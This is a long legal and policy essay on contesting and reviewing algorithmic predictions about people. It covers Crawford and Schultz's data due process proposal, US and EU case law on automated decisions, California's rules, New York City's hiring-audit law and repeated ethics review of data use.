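In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court considered New York City's practice of letting caseworkers stop welfare payments to people they thought ineligible and offering a hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the city had to hold the hearing first, because welfare paid for food, housing and medical care. The city had to give recipients adequate notice and let them present witnesses, evidence and arguments, but it did not need to hold a full trial.

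Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, as long as a thorough one followed. Eligibility for those benefits doesn't depend on financial need, so the justices thought a mistake would usually do less damage. US courts still use the test from that case, which weighs three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
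3. what the government would lose by providing the safeguard, including money and staff time.

Judge Henry Friendly's 1975 article *Some Kind of Hearing* lists eleven elements a hearing might include: an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it, a chance to argue against it, the right to call witnesses, knowledge of the opposing evidence, a decision based only on the evidence presented, a lawyer, a record, a statement of reasons, public attendance and review by a court. Friendly didn't think every case needed all eleven. He thought people should get more protection when they have more to lose, but he warned that the cost of protecting the undeserving would probably come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

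Crawford and Schultz would keep a hearing's tribunal, evidence, record, reasons and court review, but drop the right to call witnesses, which they think would be cumbersome. They would give people the most protection against predictions about health and predictions used by the police, and the least against predictions used in advertising. When a prediction involves both health and advertising, as in Target's pregnancy adverts, the stricter standard would apply.

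Even against a government, the constitutional right to due process doesn't cover damage to reputation alone. The Supreme Court held this in Paul v. Davis (1976), when it rejected a claim by a man whom the police had named on a flyer of "active shoplifters". In an earlier case, Wisconsin v. Constantineau, it had sided with a woman whose name officials had posted as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. So a label triggers the right when the government also takes something away. A statute modelled on these cases would probably cover the insurer's refusal but not a prediction that no one has used.

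### Notice, a hearing and a neutral judge

Notice would come in two stages. A company would first disclose the kinds of predictions it makes and the general sources of its data. For example, an employer that licensed people's search queries from Google and Bing to rank candidates would have to tell every applicant that it did so. After making a prediction about a particular person, the company would tell her what it had predicted and how to get the record behind it. Unlike notice given when data is collected, this second notice comes when the company knows what it has inferred.

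The person could then have a hearing to examine the data and the logic of the algorithm and correct the record. This requires an audit trail, a stored record of the data and the algorithm behind each decision. In 2013, according to Crawford and Schultz, no US law required companies to keep one for their predictions. If the company objected that its methods were secret, a "neutral data arbiter" could examine them for her. Crawford and Schultz suggest the FTC for this role, partly because an agency can investigate without proving that it has suffered a concrete injury. A single plaintiff often can't prove her injury without evidence that only the company holds.

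The judge should have no unwarranted bias and no financial stake in the outcome. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who had tried the case received his fee only when he convicted. An insurer that hears appeals against its own model has a similar financial interest in the outcome. Crawford and Schultz also want the arbiter to check that the people who design a system and the people who run it on individual cases have separate roles, as legislators and judges do.

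### An insurer that predicts a disease

Crawford and Schultz don't say how a hearing would be decided in their insurance example. Suppose the insurer's model is exactly as accurate as the invented shop's, so it flags 414 of 10,000 applicants, and the insurer refuses them all. Of those 414, 120 have the disease and 294 don't.

A woman refused by the insurer would learn that it had predicted the disease, what data it had used, such as her pharmacy purchases, and how to see the record. She could show that she had bought the pills for her sister, or that the purchases were made by someone with the same name. She could also challenge the model's logic by pointing out that 71% of the people it flags are healthy.

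She might not gain much from a hearing, because Crawford and Schultz would have the arbiter review only the process and not "the actual result". A footnote suggests that a judge could cancel the decision and make the company decide again properly. The insurer would then have to disregard her sister's pills, but it could still refuse her for other reasons.

Challenging the prediction is harder for a healthy woman who really did buy the pills for herself, because the record contains no mistake. Under Friendly's list, she could offer a medical examination, which would settle the question. But to rebut a guess about her health, she would have to give the insurer real medical information she may have preferred to keep private.

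If she is one of the 120 who have the disease, an accurate hearing will confirm it. A hearing therefore helps most when a company has guessed wrongly about someone. It does little for someone whose secret a company has correctly inferred, although that injury is the one most clearly about privacy. At best she learns what the company knows and why. Crawford and Schultz cite legal scholars who value this for its own sake, because people want to understand decisions about themselves even when they can't change them.

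Notice can also cause the harm it is supposed to remedy. If Target had been required to write to every customer it predicted was pregnant, the letter could have reached the father in Minneapolis before his daughter told him she was pregnant. A company could send a vague message asking the customer to log in, but this protects her only if nobody else reads her account.

Congress had already handled this differently for US health insurance. Since January 2014, the Affordable Care Act has barred insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of an existing illness, so customers don't need to disprove a prediction that the insurer can't act on. The example is still realistic for life insurance, where companies can generally turn people down because of their health.

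### Earlier work on automated government

The proposal builds on Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), which studied government software that cut off Medicaid and food stamps, barred people from flights and identified parents who supposedly owed child support. Some systems did not give people proper notice, and the benefits software in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail. Programmers also accidentally changed the rules when they translated them into code, so a state could deny benefits under a policy that no official had adopted.

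Citron doubted that ordinary hearings were adequate, since officials tend to assume that the computer is right. An expert could explain why it was wrong, but the Mathews test would probably weigh against paying for one. If an expert charges $50,000 to analyse the software and a claimant has lost $3,000 in benefits, the expert costs far too much for that case alone. But if the same programming error has cost 500 people $3,000 each, the total loss is $1.5 million. Citron argued that the test handles this badly, because the expert's fee is high and fixed while the benefits of the analysis build up over many cases.

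She proposed cheaper safeguards. Agencies would keep audit trails, train staff to distrust automated results, test their software regularly and make hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on its output. More than a decade later, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) again attributed the difficulty of challenging automated decisions to missing audit trails and people's tendency to trust computers.

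In Michigan, the right to appeal did not by itself prevent thousands of false accusations of unemployment fraud, partly because people didn't know about the accusations in time. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software that inferred fraud from mismatches between records. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 decisions that the software had made without human help and found that 93% were wrong.

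Teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district used scores from a private company's software to help decide whom to dismiss, and the company kept its calculations secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to pursue a due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He noted that even a proven error might go uncorrected, since changing one score could alter the others. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't check. The teachers had a public employer, valuable jobs at stake and a union that could pay for lawyers, advantages few people have when an app misjudges them.

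The law professor Ian Kerr, whom Crawford and Schultz cite, had a more basic concern about predictions that others use to narrow a person's options, such as a no-fly list. He distinguished these from predictions that help her choose, such as a lawyer's advice about a likely verdict. With a no-fly list, officials stop someone from travelling because of what she might do, without having to prove that she has done anything. Kerr connected this with the presumption of innocence, which he saw as one of several limits on what the powerful may assume about people without testing the evidence in their presence.

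Kerr's comparison with the presumption of innocence is useful, but the argument is much stronger for parole decisions and flight bans than for loans. A criminal court presumes innocence because punishment is severe and the state carries the burden of proof. A lender that declines an application isn't accusing anyone of a crime, and it has to estimate the risk before it lends. Kerr's argument also leads to a different rule from Crawford and Schultz's. They would let an organisation make a prediction and then give the person a chance to object, whereas a real presumption of innocence would prevent some predictions from counting against the person at all.

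In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) came closer to the data due process proposal. They wanted regulators to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to have meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorized them.

### Offers that nobody sees

Crawford and Schultz concede that individual hearings work poorly when a person never learns what she has missed, such as a job advert or a cheap insurance offer that didn't appear in her search results. Notice can't easily fix this, because telling her that a company withheld a job advert would mean telling her about the job. Online advertisers also choose adverts every time a page loads, so a person notified of each choice would soon stop reading the notices.

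For these cases, Crawford and Schultz suggest a "structural" form of due process, in which public agencies do most of the oversight and auditing. This is sensible, but it doesn't give individuals a hearing. An agency that inspects a year of adverts may find that women saw fewer engineering jobs, but the women affected may never find out. One of Crawford and Schultz's main examples, a landlord who hides housing adverts from some groups, is almost entirely a case of this kind.

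### Forecasts that nobody can disprove

Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue in *The Prediction Society* that the law should treat forecasts differently from other inferences because nobody can show that a forecast is false until the predicted time comes. A person can disprove a false claim that she has a disease, for example, but not a claim that she will default in three years. Rights to correct inaccurate data are of little use against a statement that is not yet true or false.

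Matsumi and Solove add that acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check. If a lender refuses a man a loan, nobody will find out whether he would have defaulted. Some forecasts also help cause what they predict, for example when a lender charges a man more because he looks risky and he then can't keep up with the higher payments. They also object that forecasts built on past data extend past inequality into the future.

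These are good objections to a hearing about one person's forecast, but that person may still have something to contest. She can show that a debt in her file belongs to somebody else. She can also challenge the model's accuracy for groups, which can be checked. If a lender gives 1,000 borrowers a 15% chance of default, about 150 of them should default. If only 60 do, the estimates are too high. One borrower's repayment doesn't show that her estimate was wrong, because the model predicts that 85% of the group will repay.

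That check fails if the lender refuses everyone with a score of 15%. It could lend to 200 of these applicants, chosen at random, and see whether about 30 default, as the model implies, or about 12, as they would if the true risk were 6%. The lender would lose money on some of those loans, so it has little reason to run the experiment unless a regulator insists, and a refused applicant can't run it.

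In Crawford and Schultz's insurance example, the insurer predicts that a customer has a disease. A doctor can check that now, so the objection mostly doesn't apply. It applies fully to their employer example, because honesty is hard to test even in the present, and to nearly all credit scoring.

Matsumi and Solove also argue that individual redress can't solve problems that affect society as a whole. Mireille Hildebrandt agreed when she reviewed a draft on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. She thought most of their points had been made before but could start a new conversation in the United States. She also noted that data needn't be true to count as personal data under European law, so people have some rights over a forecast without having to prove it false. According to her review, Matsumi and Solove want laws that require predictions to be scientifically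 testable, give them expiry dates and let people escape the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify. She thought the EU's AI Act already supplied many of their solutions.

Individual cases can still help other people. Crawford and Schultz cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who saw due process partly as a way to manage large systems, in which complaints reveal errors and officials correct the cause. The Houston teachers' case worked this way. But this process finds only the problems that people complain about, and a model that makes no errors in its own terms may still steer loans away from poor districts. Some critics therefore question whether organisations should use such models at all, a question that a person would have little opportunity to raise at a hearing about her own score. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* introduced a paper that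 disputes vendors' promises of more accurate, fair and efficient decisions about loans, hiring and child protection.

### Contesting a credit score in Europe

Among laws in force, the GDPR comes closest to data due process. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

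For years it was unclear whether Article 22 covered credit scores, since the agency that calculates a score usually isn't the lender that uses it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first had the chance to interpret the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The German case is usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated probabilities and that lenders made the decisions. The Court disagreed, the National Law Review reported, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

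The ruling closes a loophole that would have let the lender say it had only followed the score and the agency say it had only supplied one, leaving the applicant with nobody to question. It also applies the law to the prediction itself, much as Crawford and Schultz wanted. But it didn't end credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons explains that the Court returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allowed the practice. According to another firm, Arthur Cox, the ruling also left open how much an agency has to explain.

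An Austrian case took up that question. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused, even though the company had told her nothing more. She went to another court, whose expert listed what she would need, as recorded in CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025):

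- the personal data used as factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different people get the same value, for example an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

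In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), handing over an algorithm isn't a clear enough explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see. Countries can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

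This is close to Crawford and Schultz's hearing with a neutral examiner. Telling people what would have changed the result is especially useful. If CK learned that she would have passed at a different address, she could correct an old address or object that the company was judging her by her neighbours. Companies that use a language model to assess people can produce this sort of explanation if they save the exact input and run the model again with one fact changed, although the answer may vary between runs even when the input is the same.

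The case also shows how long it takes to enforce the right. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the one in Luxembourg, and the Court left it to the Austrian judges to apply the answer. Throughout that time, CK was asking why she had been refused a contract worth €120 a year, and was not yet trying to overturn the refusal. Few people would persist for that long, but the ruling binds courts across the EU, so it also helps people who would have given up.

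In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, as long as people are notified and can contest the decision and obtain human intervention. That brings British law nearer to Crawford and Schultz's model, in which a company may make a prediction first and answer challenges afterwards.

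### California's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using the technology for a significant decision, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a result. In some cases a business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

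Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. The final list omits insurance, which an earlier draft had included, so making insurance decisions wouldn't by itself require the insurer Crawford and Schultz describe to comply. The rules also exclude advertising, including the hidden offers that Crawford and Schultz found hardest to deal with. A business is entirely exempt if a person who understands the system's output reviews it, considers other relevant information and can change the decision.

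This last limit gives companies a reason to put an employee between the model and the applicant. If she really considers each case, the applicant gets something like a hearing without asking for one. But an employee who approves 300 results in an eight-hour shift has under two minutes for each, and Citron's point about trust in computers suggests that she will mostly agree with the model. The regulator would then have to show that her review was a formality.

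### How often people object

Regulators publish little about how often people use these rights against automated predictions. The best available comparison is American health insurance, where insurers must tell patients about a refusal and let them appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

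Many of those refusals to pay a bill were probably too small or too clearly correct to be worth disputing. People who are refused cover altogether would have more reason to object. Still, if 1% of the 414 people refused by the imaginary insurer appealed, there would be only about four appeals, about three of them from healthy people. The other 291 healthy people would remain without cover. If 20% appealed, about 59 of the 294 healthy people would get a hearing, and the insurer would have to hold about 83 hearings in all.

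## The argument for continual questioning of data practices

Hearings depend on the few people who know about a prediction and are willing to dispute it. A regulator, an auditor or an organisation's own staff could examine the organisation's data use on people's behalf, and repeat the examination every year or whenever the use changes. Crawford and Schultz come close to this with their public audits of offers that nobody sees, and their neutral arbiter could also "routinely examine" companies whose predictions cause harm.

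### Why one review may not be enough

The fuller argument below is a reconstruction from papers that Crawford wrote with various colleagues.

1. When an organisation collects data, nobody can list every harm the data may cause.
2. Some of the harms appear only when somebody uses the data, and often people recognise them only in hindsight.
3. The people affected seldom see the use, so nobody can rely on them to report it.
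4. A review covers only the uses, methods and other datasets that the reviewers know about that day.
5. So somebody has to repeat the review for as long as an organisation keeps the data or a model trained on it.

The claims about collection, hindsight and the people affected come from Crawford and Schultz, who write that people rarely receive meaningful notice of a prediction before someone acts on it. The claim about a single review is closest to Metcalf and Crawford. Metcalf, Keller and boyd make a related point in *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, a white paper that followed two years of meetings among researchers. They write that researchers ask for consent once, at the start, but a dataset can go on producing new findings about the people in it "indefinitely".

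The argument for continual questioning requires only that some harms escape the first review and that some of those become visible later. The stronger claim that these harms are unforeseeable would undermine it, because a reviewer in year five would then be no better at foreseeing them than one in year one, and could only count the people already injured. Repeated review is most useful for harms that become easier to foresee as new datasets appear, laws change or methods improve.

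A judgment that accounts are hard to identify can become wrong as methods improve, even if the data stays the same. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, their AI system found more than half of the people, while the older method found almost none. A reviewer who had run that test with the older method could in good faith have called the accounts hard to identify, but that conclusion would be badly wrong in 2026.

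The list omits the assumptions that reviewers can find out how the organisation actually uses its data and that somebody can stop a harmful use. Most of the practical difficulties come from these two assumptions.

### Research ethics and the Common Rule

In the United States, review of research on people has long happened mainly before a study begins, when a panel called an institutional review board weighs the risks to participants. The Common Rule, which applies to federally funded studies, dates from 1981 and followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

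The board's job depends on whether the study has "human subjects". According to the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data*, a human subject in 2015 was a living person about whom a researcher obtained either data through intervention or interaction with that person, or identifiable private information. Someone who analysed a public dataset did neither, so a study could be about people without having any human subjects.

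Metcalf and Crawford complain that, because of this definition, the rule overlooked what researchers do with data once they have it. A project that links a person's accounts on several social networks and analyses her language could reveal her politics, sexual orientation or immigration status. They write that such a project would apparently have needed no review under the revision the government proposed in 2015.

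Their most famous case is Facebook's "emotional contagion" study. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Software then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Facebook did not ask them to take part and relied on the terms of service they had accepted when they signed up.

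The study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. One of its co-authors, Jeff Hancock, worked at Cornell University, whose review board had approved his part. According to the journal's editor, the board reasoned that he hadn't intervened in anybody's life because Facebook already had the data when he was invited to help analyse it. But the published article says he helped design the research. Metcalf and Crawford found no sign that anyone independent had reviewed the experiment itself, and a private company didn't need such a review.

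The Facebook case is good evidence that reviewers should look at what people do with data. It is weaker evidence for repeating the review, because a single review of Facebook's plan in 2011 would have been enough. The New York taxi records are better evidence for repeated review, because people drew the inferences about strip clubs and prayer times after the city had released the data.

The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended such experiments. She described an "A/B illusion", in which critics examine the change a company tests but overlook what it was already doing. Facebook's ordinary feed also affected people's moods, and no ethics board had approved that either. Meyer was arguing that companies should be free to experiment, but her argument also supports reviewing their everyday practice. Metcalf and colleagues ask when ethical controls should apply if a company's experiments have no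 clear beginning or end. With a yearly review, at least nobody would have to identify when business became research.

The government published the final Common Rule in January 2017, and researchers had to comply with most of it from January 2019. The final version dropped the plan to exclude public datasets from the rule, but the effect is similar because research using publicly available information is exempt from ordinary board review, even when the information identifies people.

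Boards still have to re-examine riskier studies at least once a year. But the new rule ended that duty for studies with only data analysis left, unless a board decides otherwise. Data research therefore loses its later review at the stage when researchers learn what the data can reveal, though the change makes sense for a drug trial, where the physical danger is over by then. Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. A board therefore couldn't count Alice's higher insurance premium as a risk of the invented study of smokers.

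One provision, by contrast, requires federal agencies to reconsider at least every four years what makes information identifiable and whether new techniques can identify people. This is a recurring review of the rule itself, for a reason close to Metcalf and Crawford's. A 2014 National Academies report suggested going further, with an independent body that would have given boards continuing advice on measuring risk.

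### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Data follow the same pattern. In its first month, a shop can delete its loyalty-card records in an afternoon, but it has no evidence that they are dangerous. Suppose it then sells a copy to one firm, and each buyer sells a copy to one new firm every year. Two firms hold the records after one year and 32 after five. If a reviewer then discovers that the records reveal pregnancies, the shop can delete only its own copy. ICE had a milder version of this problem when it tried to find every copy of the Medicaid file.

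Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Lawyers and officials foresaw some privacy harms years ahead, and some organisations have given up data they had long used. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would delete the face-recognition templates of more than a billion people. It kept the underlying software, so the argument for recurring review has to cover models as well as data.

Collingridge advised people to choose options that they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep watching for mistakes, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Repeated review lets an organisation watch for mistakes. To keep correction cheap, it also has to record who received its data, limit the number of copies and know which models it trained on the data. A reviewer can't reconstruct this years later if nobody wrote it down.

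### Impact assessments and monitoring

In a 2018 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, Crawford and Schultz, with Dillon Reisman and Meredith Whittaker, proposed a review procedure for government agencies called an "algorithmic impact assessment". An agency would publish its definition of an automated decision system and list the systems it had or planned to get. It would assess how each one might affect the communities concerned, and invite public comments before acquiring a new one. Outside researchers would have access to the systems to track their effects over time. People could challenge an inadequate assessment, and the agency would renew its assessments regularly.

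The outside researchers matter most, because an agency that assesses itself may miss the same problems as the staff who chose the system. But the proposal covers only public bodies, so it wouldn't have applied to Target. Canada has since adopted part of the proposal. Its federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system, publish the result and update it on a schedule.

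The GDPR also applies to private companies. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, for example by profiling people to make significant decisions about them. It must review the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities lists social changes, such as a group becoming more vulnerable to discrimination, as possible reasons for a review. On that reading, a European company that holds records of visits to abortion clinics should review its assessment if abortion law changes, even if it has done nothing new with the records.

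The weakness of this duty to reassess is that it takes effect only after someone notices that the risk has changed. A company that doesn't know about another firm's new dataset won't know that its own records have become more revealing. A fixed date for reassessment would avoid this problem. The GDPR also doesn't require companies to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't easily check whether companies have repeated them.

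The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems after their release. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Organisations that use the system must watch how it works and tell the provider about problems. The high-risk list covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and recruitment, including software that targets job adverts, so the monitoring would cover at least some of the adverts that people never see. Pregnancy predictions for a shop's marketing aren't on the list, and the monitoring duty doesn't extend to police forces' sensitive operational data.

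The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. There is not yet a substantial record of how well the monitoring works.

New York City has the longest record of mandatory, repeated audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of certain hiring software.

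| | Who reviews | When the review recurs | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic impact assessment, as proposed in 2018 | The agency and outside researchers | On a regular schedule | The public |
| GDPR impact assessment | The organisation using the data | When the risk changes | The organisation, and regulators who ask |
| AI Act monitoring | The provider | Throughout the system's life | The provider, and authorities after a serious incident |
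| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Every year | The public, in summary |

### New York's yearly audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The law applies to software that substantially helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

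Auditors compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

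*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students posing as job seekers looked for audits and notices from 391 employers five months after enforcement began, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and each employer decides whether its own use qualifies. Two firms could buy the same program and disagree about whether the law applies to them. An employer that published nothing might have no such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have done an audit and hidden it.

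Hiding an audit with poor results can cost less than publishing it. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. Publishing the audit could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs much more.

Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the software, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Some of the 13 follow-up reports appeared to use data from the same period as the first, so they could hardly have revealed anything new. Employers and auditors also tended to replace the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could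 check whether a tool had become fairer.

Many of the audits were poor evidence even when they were published. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors made up the scores with a random-number function. Of all the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example above also had 25 applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125, or 32%, and their ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the rate would be 65 ÷ 125, or 52%, and the ratio would be 1.04. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. As they say, this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%.

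The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the state's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the DCWP. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

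Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the DCWP didn't routinely check whether employers had repeated their audits. It relied mainly on complaints, which it said was all its resources allowed, and it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations, including one to monitor the yearly audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, reports the same main findings.

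Crawford and Schultz would expect this shortage of complaints. When the software rejects an applicant, she sees an ordinary rejection. She can't know that the employer should have published an audit, because she doesn't know how much weight it gave to the score. Auditors are needed because applicants can't see these problems themselves, so relying on applicants to report violations defeats the purpose of the law.

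Local Law 144 therefore shows that a yearly audit requirement can fail when employers decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints. It doesn't test the whole case for continual questioning, because the auditors answer the same question every year. If a hiring program began to reject people whose records suggested an illness, its ratios for sex and race might not change, and the next audit would then miss the problem.

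### Reviews with and without consequences

New York has also reviewed its own use of AI more than once. In 2023 the Comptroller criticised how city agencies governed their use of AI, and his staff later followed up. By April 2026 the city had written definitions, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. It still had no complete list of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June. By August the city had budgeted for six posts there but announced little else.

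The second look was useful because it showed which promises the city had only partly kept. But the Comptroller can only recommend changes, and after three years the city had only partly adopted them. An earlier city task force on automated decisions, which included Whittaker, had even less information. Some members complained in 2019 that the city wouldn't tell them which systems it used.

A better result came from outside government. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, after the companies had released new versions. The error rates for these women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Software from Amazon and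 Kairos, which the first test had not included, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos before, so this comparison can't prove that publicity caused the improvement, and the three companies may already have been working on it. Still, the changes were large and quick, and no agency had to enforce them. The researchers needed no permission or complaints, used the same photographs both times, and named the companies.

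Something similar is possible for privacy. An organisation that holds old records could recruit a few hundred volunteers from the people in them, run the newest AI system on their data each year, and ask them which of its guesses are right. Radway and colleagues' phone study worked in much this way. If the share of correct guesses rose, the organisation would know that its data had become more revealing. The test would miss anything nobody thought to ask the system, but it could be run before anyone had been harmed.

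### Cost, delay and paperwork

Review costs money and can itself do damage. Metcalf and Crawford describe a study in which doctors followed a simple checklist when inserting catheters in intensive care, saving 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. The research team faced penalties because federal agencies decided that it should have obtained consent from every patient and doctor. Requiring a yearly review of every harmless dataset would produce more cases like this and leave reviewers less time for dangerous data. Organisations could limit the burden by reviewing large or sensitive collections on a schedule and others only when their use changes, but this would still depend partly on an initial guess about which data is dangerous.

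Repeating a review is also easier than doing it thoroughly, so reviews easily become paperwork. Developers on Hugging Face had mostly copied the risk sections of their model cards. To see how much the quality of a review matters, suppose a harmful use of data starts at a random time between reviews and affects 100 people a month until a reviewer notices it.

| How often reviewers look | Chance that they notice each time | Average delay | People affected |
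|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 100% | 6 months | 600 |
| Once a year | 50% | 18 months | 1,800 |
| Every three months | 50% | 4.5 months | 450 |
| Every three months | 10% | 28.5 months | 2,850 |

One good review a year is more useful here than four careless ones, which could also make matters worse by reassuring people. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

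Careful review requires some sensitive information. To find out whether hiring software treats Black applicants fairly, an auditor has to know which applicants are Black, and many don't say. The auditor could guess from names and addresses, but would then be making the kind of inference the review is meant to control. Asking applicants directly and keeping their answers from the people who hire seems better, though some will still decline.

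Even in the best row of the table, 450 people are affected before anyone notices. Repeated review is reasonable when an organisation can compensate people or put things right, for instance by reopening a loan application. It does little for a woman whose family has learned of her pregnancy from an advert, because no later review can undo the disclosure. Preventing harms like hers requires checking each new use in advance or forbidding some uses altogether.

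## Legal limits set before a harm is known

Lawmakers sometimes forbid a use of information before it has hurt many people. In 2008, when genetic testing was still uncommon, the US Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which prohibits health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic information against them. Few cases of such discrimination had come to light, but legislators could see why insurers and employers might be tempted, and they worried that fear of discrimination was keeping people from useful tests. Because the law covers genetic information in general, they didn't need to predict which genes scientists would discover next.

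A law on predictions could work the same way, by protecting the inferred fact, setting standards for inferences, restricting the trained model, or forbidding particular uses of the result. Lawmakers have tried, or scholars have worked out, a version of each.

### Treating inferred facts as protected data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to information about subjects such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a special justification, such as explicit consent, to process it. For years it was unclear whether this protection extended to ordinary data from which someone could infer such information. The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20, 2022).

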